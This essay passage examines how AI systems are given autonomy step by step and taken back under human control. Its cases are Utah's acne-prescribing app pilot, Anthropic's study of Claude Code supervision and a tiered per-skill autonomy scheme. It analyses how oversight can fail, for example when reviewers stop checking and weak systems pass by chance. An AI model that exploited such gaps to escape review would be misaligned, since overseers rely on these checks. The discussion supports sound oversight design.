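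The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the app must agree with the physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app may prescribe only creams and other topical treatments. It must turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The Office calls these rules "hard stops", and the app can't advance to the next stage if it has missed one. The Office also wants the app's record on hard stops to cover "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

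### What an error-free record shows

If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the tool's true error rate could still be above zero, because one that makes occasional mistakes can get 100 in a row right by chance.

If each prescription is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 correct prescriptions with no errors and 0.6% after 500.

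The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. In the trial with first-responder trainers, only 8 of 17 rejected the wrong suggestion. If physicians caught errors at that rate, the bounds would be 17/8 times as high, or about 6.4% and 1.3%. Utah's second reviewer helps in the first stage. Two physicians who each catch 8 errors in 17, and whose misses are unrelated, would together catch about 72%, which lowers the bound after 100 cases to about 4.2%. (Physicians looking at acne may of course do much better than trainers watching a video.)

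The bounds also assume that the cases are independent and that each has the same chance of an error, but that chance may vary because patients' faces differ. If only five of the first 100 patients have dark skin, five correct prescriptions are consistent with an error rate of up to 45% in that group, so a bound based on all 100 patients may be too low for them.

Utah has dealt with a version of this problem in an earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 for each group of medicines, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another. If all 250 were right and the reviewers missed nothing, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would be 1.2%.

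Nolla's test is less strict than requiring an error-free record. An app can pass by agreeing with physicians in exactly 95 of 100 cases, although its long-run disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. That isn't an error rate, because many disagreements will be harmless, such as a preference for a different cream. But with that much disagreement possible, the ban on missed hard stops and serious adverse events matters more than the 95% threshold.

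Even 500 patients are too few to rule out rare harms. Showing that a serious reaction happens to fewer than one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no such reaction. Evidence from 500 patients is tolerable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be a poor basis for letting a system prescribe insulin.

In the third stage, errors become harder to see. Suppose the app treats 1,000 patients in a month and makes a mistake with 1% of them. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. If the reviewer catches only 8 errors in 17, the chance that the month's review finds nothing rises to 62%. Reviewing every side effect will reveal some of the missed mistakes, but not those where the patient simply got a cream that doesn't work.

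### Who decides in Utah

Nolla can't decide on its own to give its app more autonomy. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months, and Nolla, the Office and the state's licensing division must all sign any change to the safety protocol. The state can also end the pilot at any time.

Physicians have limited say in these decisions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and it reminded the board that its role is advisory. The refusal was reasonable for that phase, but it didn't address the board's worry about what would happen once the reviews became less frequent.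 The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since set up regular meetings with a working group from the board, and presents new proposals to it.

Supervising physicians remain just as responsible when fewer prescriptions are reviewed. Every prescription in these pilots goes out under a supervising physician's licence, including those in the third stage that no physician has read. Zheng and colleagues warn that this kind of arrangement may hold someone responsible for results they couldn't meaningfully control. Supervising physicians therefore have good reason to want a say in when the app moves up a stage.

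### Experienced users of Claude Code

Utah increases autonomy by formal decision, while individual Claude Code users increase it by changing a setting. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, experienced users approved fewer actions in advance than new users but interrupted more often (about 9% of turns, compared with 5%).

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively watching. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical and stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones.

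Several facts make the figures hard to interpret:

- The averages cover all sessions, so they don't show that people interrupt more in the sessions they auto-approve.
- Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction anyway.
- The default at the time was to ask for approval, so some new users may simply not have found the setting yet.
- In a large sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed.

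Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a good sign too. Both readings may be right, but if more or fewer interruptions can each be a sign of healthy supervision, we can't judge the quality of supervision by counting them.

The study is therefore evidence that users supervise differently, with less approval, but not that they supervise better. Showing that would require measuring how many harmful actions users stop while watching. Anthropic's later experiment with planted dangerous commands didn't measure this, because it tested people who were answering approval requests.

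Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, since this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent, though its account of approval fatigue does support the conclusion. Anthropic also acknowledges in the study that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test the result before they release it. A trainer, by contrast, can't test a siren's effect on a trainee before using it.

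Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is an example of the lopsided rule, though the study doesn't show that Claude stopped at the right moments.

### Autonomy earned one skill at a time

A system that is good at adjusting a siren's volume may be bad at choosing when a simulated patient should get worse. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose giving an AI agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. Each skill moves through four tiers:

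| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watch people work, without producing anything | Guides it |
| Sandbox | Produce isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Propose outputs for real use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Act alone while software monitors quality | Steps in for exceptions |

Moving from observation to the sandbox requires only a person's authorisation. After that, the system looks at successive batches of outputs and calculates the share that a person had to correct. A skill can move up when:

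1. the correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier,
2. the rate is also below a fixed limit,
3. enough outputs reach a minimum quality score, if a validated scoring program exists,
4. a person explicitly authorises the move.

The system can reduce a skill's autonomy without authorisation. It does this automatically if the correction rate gets too high or the inputs look too unfamiliar, and the skill then has to qualify again.

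Setting autonomy separately for each skill is better than using a single setting for the whole system, and it follows the same logic as Utah's change to the Doctronic pilot. However, the first condition of the promotion rule, read literally, blocks a skill that has never needed a correction, because its correction rate can't fall below zero.

Repeated testing also gives weak skills a good chance of passing by luck. Suppose each batch has 50 outputs, the correction limit is 4%, and a skill's true correction rate is 10%. The skill has about a one in ten chance of meeting the first two conditions in any one batch, but nearly an even chance of meeting them at least once in six batches. The person who authorises the promotion should therefore see the whole record, not just the batch that passed.

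Another weakness is that a low correction rate can mean that the reviewer has stopped looking. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring reviewers and planting occasional errors. The problem gets worse in the top tier, where people see only the exceptions. Fewer outputs get checked, so fewer get corrected, and the rate meant to trigger a demotion may stay low while quality falls. Detecting the decline then depends mostly on automatic quality scores.

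The evidence so far is thin. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one AI model scored another's answers from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received structured material on an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of producing answers. The pilot did not test whether the promotion rule picks out the skills that are ready.

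### When to take autonomy away

Triggers for a cut should be in place before the system gets any autonomy, because people who have come to rely on a system may be slow to restrict it. These would suit the siren system:

| Trigger | What changes | When autonomy returns |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails | The system makes no changes based on that sensor | When the sensor works and a trainer confirms it |
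| Conditions are unfamiliar, such as a new protective suit | New stressors need sign-off | When the system has a record in those conditions |
| Trainers override more often | That kind of recommendation needs sign-off | When someone has found the cause |
| The model changes | Every skill the update affects needs sign-off | When the new version has its own record |
| Someone is seriously hurt | All automatic changes stop | When the training centre decides |

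Utah has a rule like the last one. A critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event pauses the app's autonomy and brings back physician review of every prescription. The company must report the event within 24 hours.

The trigger for overrides requires a choice about how much evidence to wait for. Suppose trainers normally refuse 10% of quiet sirens, and the system loses its autonomy when they refuse or switch off more than 20%:

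| Recommendations counted | Chance of a false alarm at the normal 10% | Chance of a cut if refusals rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | 7% | 62% |
| Last 50 | 1% | 92% |

The longer count is more reliable in both columns, but a bad system could start dozens of unwanted sirens before that count triggers a cut. Since a mistaken cut does little harm here, a centre might use both, with the short count prompting a message to the lead trainer and the long count triggering the cut.

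Overrides can increase even when the system hasn't got worse. A new lead trainer who wants gentler exercises, for example, could double the refusals in a week. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of an increase, each with its own remedy. If the experts have changed how they work, the system needs new examples. If the system has deteriorated, someone should roll it back and review it more often. If the standard for judging it has changed, the old scores need recalculating before anyone compares them with new ones.

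The release of a new model version should itself trigger a reassessment of autonomy, because there may be no visible sign of a problem. If 500 error-free cases support a 0.6% upper bound on the old version's error rate, they are only weak evidence about a new version that interprets sensor data differently. Testing the new version on recorded sessions before release can shorten the time needed to gather new evidence.

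### Handing control back

A cut in autonomy often gives control to someone who hasn't been following what was happening. For example, a trainer may have spent the last ten minutes with another trainee when the system's stress estimate fails. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a sense of the process before taking over, but the trainer has only a few seconds.

In their review, Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals about when and why control is shifting, and ample warning before automation disengages. They draw on a model of *situation awareness*, in which a person has to notice what is happening, understand it, and predict what comes next. A message such as "Automation off" doesn't help a person do any of these.

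Many failures come without warning, so the system has to create the time itself. For the siren system, a handover could go like this:

1. The system stops adding stressors and cancels any that are already scheduled. Otherwise an aggressive dog might enter the scene while the trainer is still reading.
2. The tablet shows the reason and the current state: "Skin sensor lost at 14:20. Siren and rain are on. Patient stable."
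3. It lists what has changed since the trainer last looked, and what will happen next if she does nothing.
4. The trainer presses "I have control". Until then, the system keeps to the safe default and alerts a second trainer if nobody responds.
5. The system returns only the decisions it can no longer make. If the stress estimate has failed, it can still keep the log and run the mannequin.

The fourth step prevents the software from giving up control without the trainer noticing. It can't show that she understands the situation, because people press buttons without reading. The safe default should therefore be a state the exercise can stay in for several minutes.

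Handing an acne case back to a physician is much easier, because the physician gets the questionnaire and face scans, and the patient's skin will look the same in an hour. When the situation keeps changing during a handover, people need practice to make up for some of the missing time. A trainer who regularly runs part of an exercise by hand will need less explanation when the system fails, and a centre can schedule this practice for quiet moments, when taking over is safe.
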